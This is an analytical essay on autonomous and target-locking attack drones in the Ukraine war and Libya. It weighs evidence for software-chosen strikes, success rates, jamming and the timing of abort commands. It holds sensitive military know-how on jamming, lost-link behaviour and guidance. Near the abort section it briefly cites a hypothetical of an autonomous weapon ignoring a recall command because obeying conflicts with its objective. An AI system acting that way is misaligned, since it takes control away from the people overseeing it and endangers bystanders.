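Ye and colleagues tested 11 trackers on video from a single drone at a time, flying at 80 to 120 m. They made the drone circle, swoop in and pull away, by day and by night. Over seven test videos, the best tracker switched objects' identities 256 times and the worst 6,452 times. The published scores imply that the trackers also missed between 18% and 36% of the objects' appearances, including some in which the object was out of sight and the researchers had inferred its position. The researchers traced the switches mainly to long disappearances and abrupt changes of viewpoint. When they turned off the software that corrects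 for the drone's own movement, the best tracker's count rose from 256 to 439.

These counts cover many objects at once and combine pedestrians with cars and excavators, so they can't be turned into a failure rate for a lock on one person. A weapon's lock has some advantages over the trackers in these tests. It has to hold only one object, often for less than a minute, and the object grows in the picture as the drone approaches. But CSIS found that many FPV drones still use analogue video with poor resolution, and people in a war run and take cover, unlike volunteers strolling in a park. It is hard to say whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. None of these tests measured how often a drone that locks onto one person ends up at another.

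### What a lock preserves

The software stores how a patch of the image looked and moved, and it keeps selecting whatever fits best. Even when the lock works perfectly, the software has no separate record of who the person is. *Rectifying Geometry-Induced Similarity Distortions for Real-World Aerial-Ground Person Re-Identification* (2026) calls matching by appearance "inherently fragile" when the viewpoint is extreme, and a drone's viewpoint keeps changing as it dives at someone.

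The stored picture does not include the operator's reasons for choosing the man either. The operator may have watched him fire a rifle, or known that he had come out of a particular building. If the lock slips to someone else, none of those reasons applies to the new person, but the software keeps steering as before. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting on weapons that range over wide areas has made it less predictable who force is used against, and they are particularly concerned about weapons meant for use against people. Re-acquisition error can cause this unpredictability even after a person has chosen the target.

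A lock also doesn't record whether the man is a civilian or a combatant, or detect if that changes. If the operator mistakes a farmer with a spade for a soldier with a rifle and marks him, a lock that never fails will follow the farmer until impact. If the marked man is a soldier who then drops his rifle and raises his hands, his outline changes a little, and a good tracker is designed to keep following him through such changes.

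## What is known from use in war

A drone with a target lock usually destroys itself along with whatever it hits, so outsiders have to reconstruct its flight from other evidence. Wreckage can show the drone's capabilities, but seldom how it behaved in its last minute. Video stops when the radio link fails, so the evidence is weakest for flights without a link. The army that recorded the video also decides which attacks to publish. Crews and manufacturers can describe what they intended, but they have reasons to make their weapons look good.

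### Attacks in which a person chose the target

Ukraine's FPV drones with last-mile guidance are the best-described example. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In their account, the pilot finds the target by eye before switching on the lock. The link then often fails in the last few hundred metres, where jammers protect valuable equipment, and the drone continues by itself. CSIS describes such a drone as proceeding without a human in the loop, but also concludes that decisions to attack remain "squarely in the human domain". Both statements can be true if the pilot marks the target before the drone loses its link.

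The interviews and The Fourth Law's demonstration are good evidence of how crews intend to use these drones. But the study does not trace any attack from the marking of the target to impact, so it can't show how often a drone's lock shifted from the marked target to something else.

Some accounts do not make clear whether a person or the software chooses the target. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"), its software helps distinguish a particular target, locks on to it and guides the drone to impact, "with a pilot and without one". That could mean that the software finishes an attack when the pilot's signal fails, or that the drone can search for a target with no pilot at all, which would be a much larger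 change.

People can still be in control of attacks that involve no infantry or that cover long distances. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people steered all of the machines remotely. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route alone, but one operator said he had to approach a target more than 1,250 km away mostly by hand. He receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before such a mission. CSIS notes that Ukrainians often say "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody is on board.

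Russia's Lancet is a small loitering munition made by ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov group. Russian crews have used it in Ukraine since 2022, largely against artillery and vehicles. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first, and the Lancet's operator then picks it out through the munition's camera. When Kalashnikov presented the weapon in 2019, it claimed that the Lancet could autonomously find and hit a given target. The word "given" suggests that somebody has already specified the target. Some Russian footage since 2023 shows a box around the target and a caption indicating a lock, which is consistent with software tracking the target. The footage doesn't show who or what drew the box. It also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Russian channels tend to publish hits and outsiders don't know how many Lancets missed.

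In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had brought close to the runways in trucks. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The SBU was unusually direct in saying that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route under software control. It did not say how many, and nobody outside the SBU has been able to check the claim.

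People had chosen parked military aircraft as the targets long before the trucks arrived. The operation therefore reveals little about how well software follows moving people, since a parked aircraft stays in place when a drone loses sight of it. It does show how far a warring party's figures can differ from other estimates. The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft, whereas American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire.

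### Libya, 2020

The first widely discussed claim that an armed drone had chosen its own targets came from the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya. Its 2021 report described fighting in March 2020, when forces of the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. It said these systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

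The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although news reports presented its account as the first killing by an autonomous drone. It named the Kargu-2 in the same sentence as piloted drones and other loitering munitions, so readers can't tell which weapon carried out which attack. The panel had evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it described no flight in which someone had switched on an autonomous mode. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn raised several of these doubts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* soon afterwards, but he thought an autonomous attack was quite possible.

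The panel's wording about the link would also fit a drone attacking coordinates entered by its operator, a capability STM advertised in 2018. Such a drone would need no link and wouldn't select its own target. The panel also called the weapons "fire, forget and find", which suggests that the drones did search for targets, but it didn't explain how it knew. STM has since denied that the drone strikes without an operator. The company knows what its software can do but may not know how its customers used it. The panel's account of Libya is therefore weak evidence that software chose a human target, but STM's denial doesn't rule that out.

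### The test near Chasiv Yar

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had attacked on their own during a test in 2024. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, he said the drones flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what he calls "Terminator mode", in which software looks for targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

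If the account is right, people chose an area and the software made every decision within it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". The crew couldn't have known who would be in the area when the search began. In ten minutes, a man walking at 1.4 m/s covers 840 m, far enough to enter or leave a small search area. Without a connection, nobody could have stopped an attack on a medic or a surrendering soldier.

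Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones inspected the area after the attack, and that observers inferred from this that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Tom's Hardware calls this the most compelling evidence yet that software alone has decided to kill people. But a later flight can find bodies and a wrecked truck without showing what hit them, and artillery or piloted drones might have been attacking the same area. The published accounts don't include enough detail to match a particular drone to a particular death.

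*New Scientist* ran the story on 10 June 2026 under a headline that stated the killings as fact. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats that headline. Small Wars Journal is more cautious and writes "if confirmed". Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story because he makes drones, and Small Wars Journal reports that he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But he told *New Scientist* that his company had not repeated the test, which is unlikely to help it sell drones.

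His account also seems to conflict with the CSIS study from early 2025, which stated that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". However, the study's interviewers could easily have missed a single secret test, and the two accounts are compatible if CSIS was describing what Ukrainian units normally did.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 left more physical evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kg of explosive over 30 to 60 km, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* ("Russians have begun mass use of autonomous Molniya drones with AI in Zaporizhzhia").

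On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister and a specialist in radio technology, reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him as saying that it had "only a camera and a computer". He said he had previously found this arrangement only on the V2U, another Russian drone, which Ukrainian military intelligence describes as a loitering munition with artificial intelligence. Within days, he wrote that Russian forces were using the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. His warnings matter as evidence because he gave them before the strike on the petrol station, so they could not have been made up to explain the later deaths.

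On 6 July, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia from the morning on. IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* ("Russia attacked infrastructure and a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, there are casualties") cites reports that Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, made during the attacks. That evening, a drone struck the grounds of one station. The administration first counted two dead, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man, and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) ("Russians struck Zaporizhzhia"). Later reports give three dead: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The third victim may have been one of the wounded. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over a suspected war crime.

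Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, describes a *New York Times* investigation that drew on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found small computers made by the American company Nvidia. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so the experts could view its stored terrain pictures and read its code. They said the code showed what kinds of targets the makers had trained the computer to recognize.

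Without an antenna, nobody could have steered the drone or called it back by radio after launch. But a drone that just flies to a preset point could also have a camera, stored terrain pictures and no antenna. The claim that software chose the target depends on the code, and outsiders have only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Even if that description is correct, it shows only what the drone could recognize. Establishing what it recognized that evening would take a record from the flight.

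Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to present Russian weapons as reckless. Ukrainian officials did show the reporters two similar drones that had not been destroyed, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers have to rely on what the experts told the reporters about it. Meduza's summary includes no Russian response.

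According to the investigators, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software was then supposed to pick a target there. Petrol stations were attacked repeatedly that day, which suggests that somebody had decided to target them. According to The Insider, the makers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The Harpy divides the choice in a similar way, with its crew picking an area and its seeker picking a radar inside it. But civilians are much more likely to be near a petrol station than near a military radar.

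The Insider also reports that the drone never reached its intended target because it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, killing the three people. If so, they died because the drone hit an obstacle, not because the software selected them. A remotely piloted drone can also hit a building, but its pilot might have seen the people and turned away. This drone's target profile, as far as anyone has described it, was for fuel tanks. Neither Meduza nor The Insider suggests that the software checked for people nearby.

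Shorter accounts leave out these distinctions. LB.ua writes, without giving a source, that analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone chose its own target. The claim appears in the introduction to an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, which makes guidance systems. It agrees with the investigators' account but omits that a person chose the petrol station. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. "Without a human in the loop" fairly describes the final approach if the experts have read the code correctly.

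### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the target | When the link ended | Basis of the account | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones with target lock | the pilot | often in the last few hundred metres | interviews and a demonstration | nobody has published how often locks slip |
| Lancet | the operator, usually after a reconnaissance drone had found it | varies, and footage seldom settles it | footage from the Russian side | misses rarely appear |
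| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | planners and pilots | during the flight, for some drones | statements by the SBU and Zelensky | number of drones that finished alone unknown; damage disputed |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | unclear | unclear; the UN panel wrote that the weapon needed no link | the panel's report | the panel described no particular autonomous attack; STM says an operator performs the strike |
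| Test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | software, within an area that people chose | no link during the search | one manufacturer | nobody saw the attacks |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | people chose the station, software reportedly an object there | no radio link after launch | wreckage and code that Ukrainian experts examined | fatal drone's wreckage unpublished; the drone hit a building |

In the two cases with the most specific claims that software chose the target, the drones had no link to their operators during the selection. The operators therefore gave up the ability to abort the attack at the same time as they gave up choosing the target. A drone that doesn't need its pilot to find a target can also fly where no radio signal reaches.

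### Success rates

The most widely quoted figures on last-mile guidance come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If every flight has the same chance of success, this cuts the average number of drones needed for one success from around 5–10 to around 1.3–1.4. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without autonomous navigation.

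| | Successful attacks | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots in general, by hand | 10–20% | 5 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilots, by hand | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

CSIS summarizes the gain as three to four times, but its own ranges allow a gain of 3.5 (70 ÷ 20) to 8 times (80 ÷ 10). Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Much of the benefit may therefore come from helping ordinary soldiers aim almost as well as experts. CSIS heard that training on the automatic functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, which would fit this explanation.

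The figures come from interviews with people in different military organizations and companies. Several of them agreed on the figures, so an invention is unlikely. But they may have been repeating a number already in circulation, and some of them sell the equipment. CSIS does not say how many flights the percentages cover, or describe a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance. If commanders gave the new modules to their better crews, or used them mostly against tanks, some of the gain would not be due to the software.

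The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. If crews launch 100 drones, 50 get close enough for the pilot to lock on to something, and 75% of those hit, the success rate is 75% per lock but 37.5% per launch. Comparing the rate per lock with a rate per launch for drones without guidance would make guidance look twice as good as it was. CSIS doesn't say which rate its interviewees meant. Its statement that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine suggests a rate per launch, but it comes from the same kind of source.

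A "success" may also be an imprecise hit. Operators told CSIS that current systems hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest. None of the percentages separates attacks on vehicles from attacks on people, who are harder to track, or shows how often drones hit the wrong object. If a drone's lock slips from a soldier to a bystander, the attack might be counted as a failure, or as a success if the crew never finds out.

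The manufacturers' claims have the same gap. ZIR's maker says it detects and locks on to targets from 1 km away, operates autonomously up to 3 km away, hits with a precision of about 90 cm, and can engage targets moving at up to 64 km/h. CSIS gives a limit of 80 km/h for VGI-9. CSIS reports no independent test of any of these numbers. The 90 cm figure is how close the drone comes to whatever it is following, whether or not that is the right person. At 25 m/s, the speed in the invented case, a drone takes two minutes to fly 3 km. If the maker's claim is right, ZIR drones could operate autonomously for ten times as long as the drone in that case.

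These figures describe the war up to early 2025, and the 70–80% is best read as what well-placed Ukrainians believed at the time. Both sides have changed their drones and their jamming since then, which could have raised or lowered the rates. The 2026 accounts of the Molniya and the Bumblebee give no comparable percentage. Kokhanovskyy says how many drones flew in his test but not how many of them hit anything.

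### How common the technology is

In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with some AI function, equal to 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones the country produced that year. The purchase count may miss AI modules that units or manufacturers fitted separately. The Fourth Law, which makes one such module, told CSIS that dozens of manufacturers were already building it into their drones and that crews were using it at the front. At a claimed $50 to $100 each, the modules are cheap enough to spread quickly.

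By August 2026, both armies were using machine vision at scale, according to Meduza, but only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Meduza gives no number. Drones that choose their own targets were still experimental on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. Beskrestnov said in July that systems for selecting targets were in the early stages of combat testing in both countries. Together with Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, these statements support the view that people still choose most targets. But the statements come largely from one side, and some units may not follow the ban.

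Beskrestnov's remark about early testing is hard to reconcile with his warning about mass use in Zaporizhzhia, unless the city was the test area. Meduza reports that Ukraine dates the Russian trials there to May and that the drones arrived in waves. A trial of a cheap plywood drone can involve many flights. Beskrestnov has also reported a version of the Geran, Russia's name for its Shahed drones, with automatic target recognition. If he is right, not every Shahed model is limited to flying to fixed coordinates.

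CSIS found only small experiments with groups of drones that coordinate with each other. In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed reports that Ukraine had sent such groups into combat and that the drones decided among themselves when and how to attack. In that arrangement, a person can still choose whom to attack and leave the timing to the software.

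The Fourth Law's plans would also take that choice away from the pilot. The company told CSIS that last-mile guidance was the first of five steps. The later steps add automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Once the first three steps are complete, the company hopes that a pilot will need only to launch the drone and pick a waypoint on the map. The pilot's last decision would then be where to send the drone, as it reportedly was in Zaporizhzhia, and the software would select what to attack there.

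## Whether an abort command arrives in time

Operators of loitering munitions can typically abort an attack after launch (European Security & Defence, 2025), but manufacturers sometimes promise more. AeroVironment claims that operators of its Switchblade 600, a larger anti-armour model, can abort "at any time" if they notice non-combatants near the target (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). American crews reportedly aborted wartime attacks with the smaller Switchblade 300 more than a dozen times in its early years to avoid civilian casualties.

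The promise that an operator can abort "at any time" is overstated, at least for the smaller model, whose operator can reportedly cancel a dive only until four seconds before impact. Aborting also requires a working link to the drone.

### From the screen to the drone

If the man in the invented case stops walking and raises his hands, the drone's camera records this at once, but the operator sees it only after the drone has sent the picture, perhaps through a relay, and the screen has displayed it. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPV pilots but doesn't make clear whether this covers the picture, the pilot's command or both. A pilot could hardly steer a fast drone by hand into a moving target with a delay that long, so the figure probably describes difficult conditions rather than every flight. At 25 m/s, the drone travels 50 to 75 m in two to three seconds. The picture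 can also freeze, and a frozen image of a man with a rifle looks much like live video of a man standing still.

The operator then has to notice the raised hands, understand what they mean and decide to stop. On a poor analogue picture, the hands may be only a few pixels across. Any calculation has to allow some time for this judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, because it presumes that human judgement is unreliable in many settings when people have less time. This is a policy demand about approving attacks, not a measured reaction time, but it gives a rough idea of how long a considered decision might take.

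An abort command can get lost between the operator and the drone, so software can send it several times. If each message has an even chance of arriving and the failures are independent, five messages give a 97% chance that at least one arrives. Under steady jamming the failures are not independent, because jamming that blocks the first message usually blocks the other four.

The drone can confirm receiving the command, but the confirmation can also get lost, and then the operator doesn't know whether the attack is still under way. A group of drones is harder to stop, since an abort that reaches five out of six leaves one attacking. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) describes the same difficulty for a team of small rovers that have to stop together when one fails at a task. If the link can drop every message, no method can guarantee coordination. The designers shortened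 each abort message to a single task number to improve its chances of arriving on time, but they suspect that late aborts may be a fundamental limitation wherever messages are delayed.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a different risk, that a weapon might receive a recall command but ignore it because obeying would conflict with its objective. The paper's example, a unit ordered to "defend at all costs", is hypothetical. A simple target lock only steers the drone towards a patch of the image, so with today's drones a lost or late command is more likely.

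After a drone receives an abort command, it still needs time and distance to turn away from its target. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 m off its path in two seconds and 40 m in four. At 25 m/s, it covers 50 to 100 m of its approach in that time. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025), a paper in reliability engineering, notes that an abort takes time and may be useless if it takes longer than finishing the mission. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) states that an override should not cause inadvertent harm to crew or vehicle. An armed drone could also harm bystanders, because if it swerves away from one person it may come down among several others with its charge still live.

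### Why links fail near the target

Radio links to attack drones tend to fail at the end of the flight, when an abort matters most. One cause is jamming. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable assets with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 to 300 m, and use larger equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas. The small jammers have an advantage because they are closer to the drone than its operator is, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 5 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 300 m from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone about 280 times stronger than the operator's.

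The jammer is close to the drone's receiver, which picks up the commands, but kilometres from the operator's receiver, which picks up the video. In principle, an operator may therefore keep watching the man for some seconds after losing the ability to stop the drone.

Armies also jam their own drones by accident. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces when CSIS did its study, said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones in shared airspace.

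Hills and buildings can block a drone's control link even without jamming. Suppose the operator's antenna is near ground level, 5 km from the target, and a ridge 20 m high stands between them, 500 m from the target. A drone that crosses the ridge and descends one metre for every ten it travels drops out of the antenna's line of sight about 210 m before impact. At 25 m/s, it flies the last 8.5 seconds without a link. An airborne relay can maintain the link, but CSIS notes that crews don't always have one.

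A satellite link avoids the ridge, but it can also drop out. The Hornet, an American-designed strike drone that Ukraine uses, can communicate through an onboard Starlink terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes make the antenna lose the satellite, as UNIAN reported in August 2026. An attack drone usually dives at the end of its flight, so this loss, too, comes just before the strike.

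A satellite link can also fail because the provider switches it off. Russian developers had been fitting Starlink terminals to drones on a large scale when SpaceX blocked the service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War. An operator who relies on such a link can stop an attack only if the provider keeps the service on.

The armed forces already know about these problems. The current US directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty software (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

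### The last useful abort

In the invented case, the drone takes 40 seconds from marking to impact and has no link to the operator for the last 12. If a command takes two to three seconds to arrive, the operator's last chance to abort comes 14 to 15 seconds before impact, when the drone is 350 to 375 m away.

The delay may instead be in the images reaching the operator. The operator can then send an abort until 12 seconds before impact, but the newest image on the screen shows the man as he was 14 to 15 seconds before impact. Either way, the operator cannot abort in response to anything that happens later than 14 to 15 seconds before impact. If the man throws down his rifle and raises his hands after that, or a child runs up to him, the drone will carry on unless its own software breaks off the attack.

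This calculation unrealistically assumes that the operator reacts instantly. The table shows how the limit changes under other assumptions. If the link fails at 300 m, the drone has 12 seconds left to turn away, so the time needed to turn does not change the limit. If the link holds, the table allows two seconds for the turn.

| Assumptions | Last moment at which a change in the scene can lead to an abort | Drone's distance |
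|---|---|---|
| Link fails at 300 m; no delay; instant reaction | 12 s before impact | 300 m |
| Link fails at 300 m; 2–3 s delay in all; instant reaction | 14–15 s | 350–375 m |
| Link fails at 300 m; 2–3 s delay each way; instant reaction | 16–18 s | 400–450 m |
| Link fails at 300 m; 2–3 s delay in all; 5 s to recognize and decide | 19–20 s | 475–500 m |
| Link holds until impact; 2–3 s delay in all; 5 s to recognize and decide; 2 s to turn away | 9–10 s | 225–250 m |

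An operator who takes five seconds to think can respond only to what happens in roughly the first half of the flight. Keeping the link until impact would give the operator ten more seconds, while removing the delay altogether would give only two or three.

The example uses 300 m, the outer edge of the jamming zones that CSIS describes, and places the man right beside the jammer. With a 200 m zone, the drone would fly without a link for eight seconds, and the last useful abort would come 10 to 11 seconds before impact. For someone near the edge of the zone, on the side the drone approaches from, the last useful abort would come even later.

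A faster drone leaves its operator much less time to abort. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* gives 300 to 500 m as the average distance at which the Hornet's cameras can acquire a target. The drone's software proposes targets and its operator only approves them, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Another Euromaidan Press article puts the drone's speed in a dive at 200 to 300 km/h. At these speeds and distances, the drone would hit its target between 3.6 seconds (300 m at 300 km/h) and 9 seconds (500 m at 200 km/h) after acquiring it. The delay that CSIS reports for FPV drones may not apply to a Starlink connection. If the delay were the same, the operator would have between 0.6 and 7 seconds to notice a change, decide to abort and let the drone turn away, provided the dive had not already broken the link.

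Approving a target at that range is nearly a final decision. Hornets are also used in large numbers. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

### What a drone does without a link

Each of the usual lost-link behaviours puts somebody at risk.

| Lost-link behaviour | In the invented case | Main drawback |
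|---|---|---|
| Continue | The drone follows its lock until impact | Nobody can respond to a surrender or a slipped lock |
| Wait | The drone breaks off and circles until the link comes back | The battery runs down, so the drone needs a further instruction for that event |
| Return | The drone flies back to its launch point | It carries a live charge towards its own side and has to know where it is |
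| Land | The drone comes down nearby | It leaves an explosive for whoever finds it |
| Destroy itself | The drone detonates in the air | Fragments may hit people below, including the man it was following |

Civilian camera drones commonly return home when the control link drops. That works well because the drone is unarmed, the pilot took off from a place clear enough for a landing, and satellite positioning usually still works. In a war, jamming may cut off the control link and satellite positioning at the same time, and a drone that doesn't know its position can't find its way back without another means of navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that compares its camera view with stored satellite images. Karmin, speaking for the company, says that after losing satellite positioning the drone can decide "somewhat"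 for itself whether to return home or fly on until the signal comes back. A civilian pilot would expect to have settled that choice before take-off.

Breaking off an attack can itself cause harm, because the drone still has to go somewhere and may endanger people there. Remotely driven cars carry a similar risk when they brake automatically as a precaution. If a car brakes because it has lost contact with its remote driver, the vehicle behind may run into it, a hazard that *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) says has received little attention.

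Designers can also make the response depend on how long the link has been down. In *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), a civil research drone has to return to its carrier. Its software predicts the carrier's movement and flies on during short interruptions, but aborts the approach after a long one. In the invented case, a drone set to abort after three seconds without a link would break off 225 m from the man, nine seconds before it would have hit him. A drone set to abort after 15 seconds would hit him first. A buyer told only that a drone "aborts on loss of link" wouldn't know how long it waits before aborting.

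The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, after losing communications, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. Under that wording, a drone may continue towards the man its operator marked but may not seek another target. The rule does not protect a marked man who surrenders. A lock that slips to a bystander would also defeat the rule's purpose, even if nobody designed the software to choose new targets.

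### Recall or resistance to jamming

A lost link does not show whether the operator wants the attack to continue or is trying to abort it, so someone has to decide before take-off which the drone should assume. If it is set to continue, nobody can recall it while the link is down. Setting it to abort instead lets anyone with a suitable jammer stop it.

Militaries have a clear reason to let a drone finish its attack after it loses contact with its operator. Euromaidan Press notes that a jammer works only against a drone that needs a radio connection to its operator. A drone that can make its final approach without one therefore makes jammers much less useful. Zhluktenko called the ability to let the drone do the rest of the work "simply wonderful". Crews who have repeatedly lost drones a few hundred metres short of a target are unlikely to want a setting that automatically ends the attack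 when the connection drops.

If drones continue their attacks when the link fails, the number of mistaken attacks depends on how often operators would have called them off. Suppose the link fails in 60 of 100 attacks, and the operators would have called off three of those 60 if the link had worked. Drones that continue complete all 60, including those three. Aborting instead prevents the three mistaken attacks but also abandons 57 that the operators wanted. An enemy who learns that jamming reliably turns the drones away also has a reason to jam all 100. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The Switchblade 300 has been waved off a dozen or so times, but there is no total number of attacks to compare that with.

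The balance also depends on the target. A tank in an empty field will probably still be a valid target 12 seconds later, so its attacker loses little by giving up the ability to abort. A person can surrender, fall wounded or walk into a crowd in that time.

Some manufacturers design their drones to abort when the link is lost. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, makes an interceptor called Blaze for use against other drones. It locks on to its target and pursues it automatically after a person has confirmed the attack, but according to UNIAN it destroys itself if the link breaks. This choice could be easier for interceptors because they may often fly over the territory they defend, where a runaway drone endangers the defender's own people. An army might not accept the same rule for drones it sends against enemy positions.

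### Keeping the pilot connected

One way to resolve the conflict is to use a link that radio jammers can't reach. Both armies in Ukraine fly FPV drones that carry video and commands through a thin optical fibre trailing behind them. The fibre also works when the drone is behind a ridge. If the fibre stayed intact until impact in the invented case and added no noticeable delay, the man could surrender as late as about seven seconds before impact and still be spared, since the operator's decision takes five seconds and the turn takes two. With the radio link, he had to surrender at least 19 to 20 seconds before impact.

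The fibre's length limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break, so the drone needs a lost-link behaviour like any other. Either an operator or software may steer a drone connected by fibre. According to GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current US directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic drone flown by hand would seem to fit that exception. If the drone has a target lock and steers itself in the final approach, software is guiding it, although the fibre gives the operator a way to intervene.

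Another partial answer is to leave the operator some control after the lock. The LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor from the company F-Drones, flies at its target by itself once the operator presses a button marked "Intercept". The operator can still control its thrust and detonate it from the ground, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. But Ukraine's defence ministry, in a statement quoted by UNIAN, says the operator controls only the speed in the final phase and everything else happens automatically.

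Detonating a drone early can stop an attack, and is quicker than turning it away. This suits an interceptor, which carries 500 g of explosive and usually meets its target high in the air. A drone diving at a man in a street would explode above or in front of him instead of hitting him, and the operator would have to judge who was underneath. Cutting the thrust is even less certain to work, because a drone already falling towards someone may keep falling towards him.

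The pilot of a drone with VGI-9 can make small adjustments after locking on. CSIS describes these as a way to choose where on a tank the drone strikes, and it is unclear whether they could make the drone miss a person by a safe distance. CSIS also says that operators can generally override automatic functions. All of these controls need the link, so they can shorten the last steps of an abort but can't help during the 12 seconds when the link is down.

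### Software that breaks off by itself

Only the drone's own software can stop an attack after the link has failed. Teledyne FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a marketing document from an American maker of thermal cameras and drone software, describes how this might work. Traditional target locks, which the company calls pixel locks, commit the drone to a target until it hits the target or loses track of it. Teledyne FLIR says its system adds software that keeps checking the approach, tracking confidence, navigation state and any operational constraints. When the conditions for an attack no longer hold, the drone can abort the attack without an operator.

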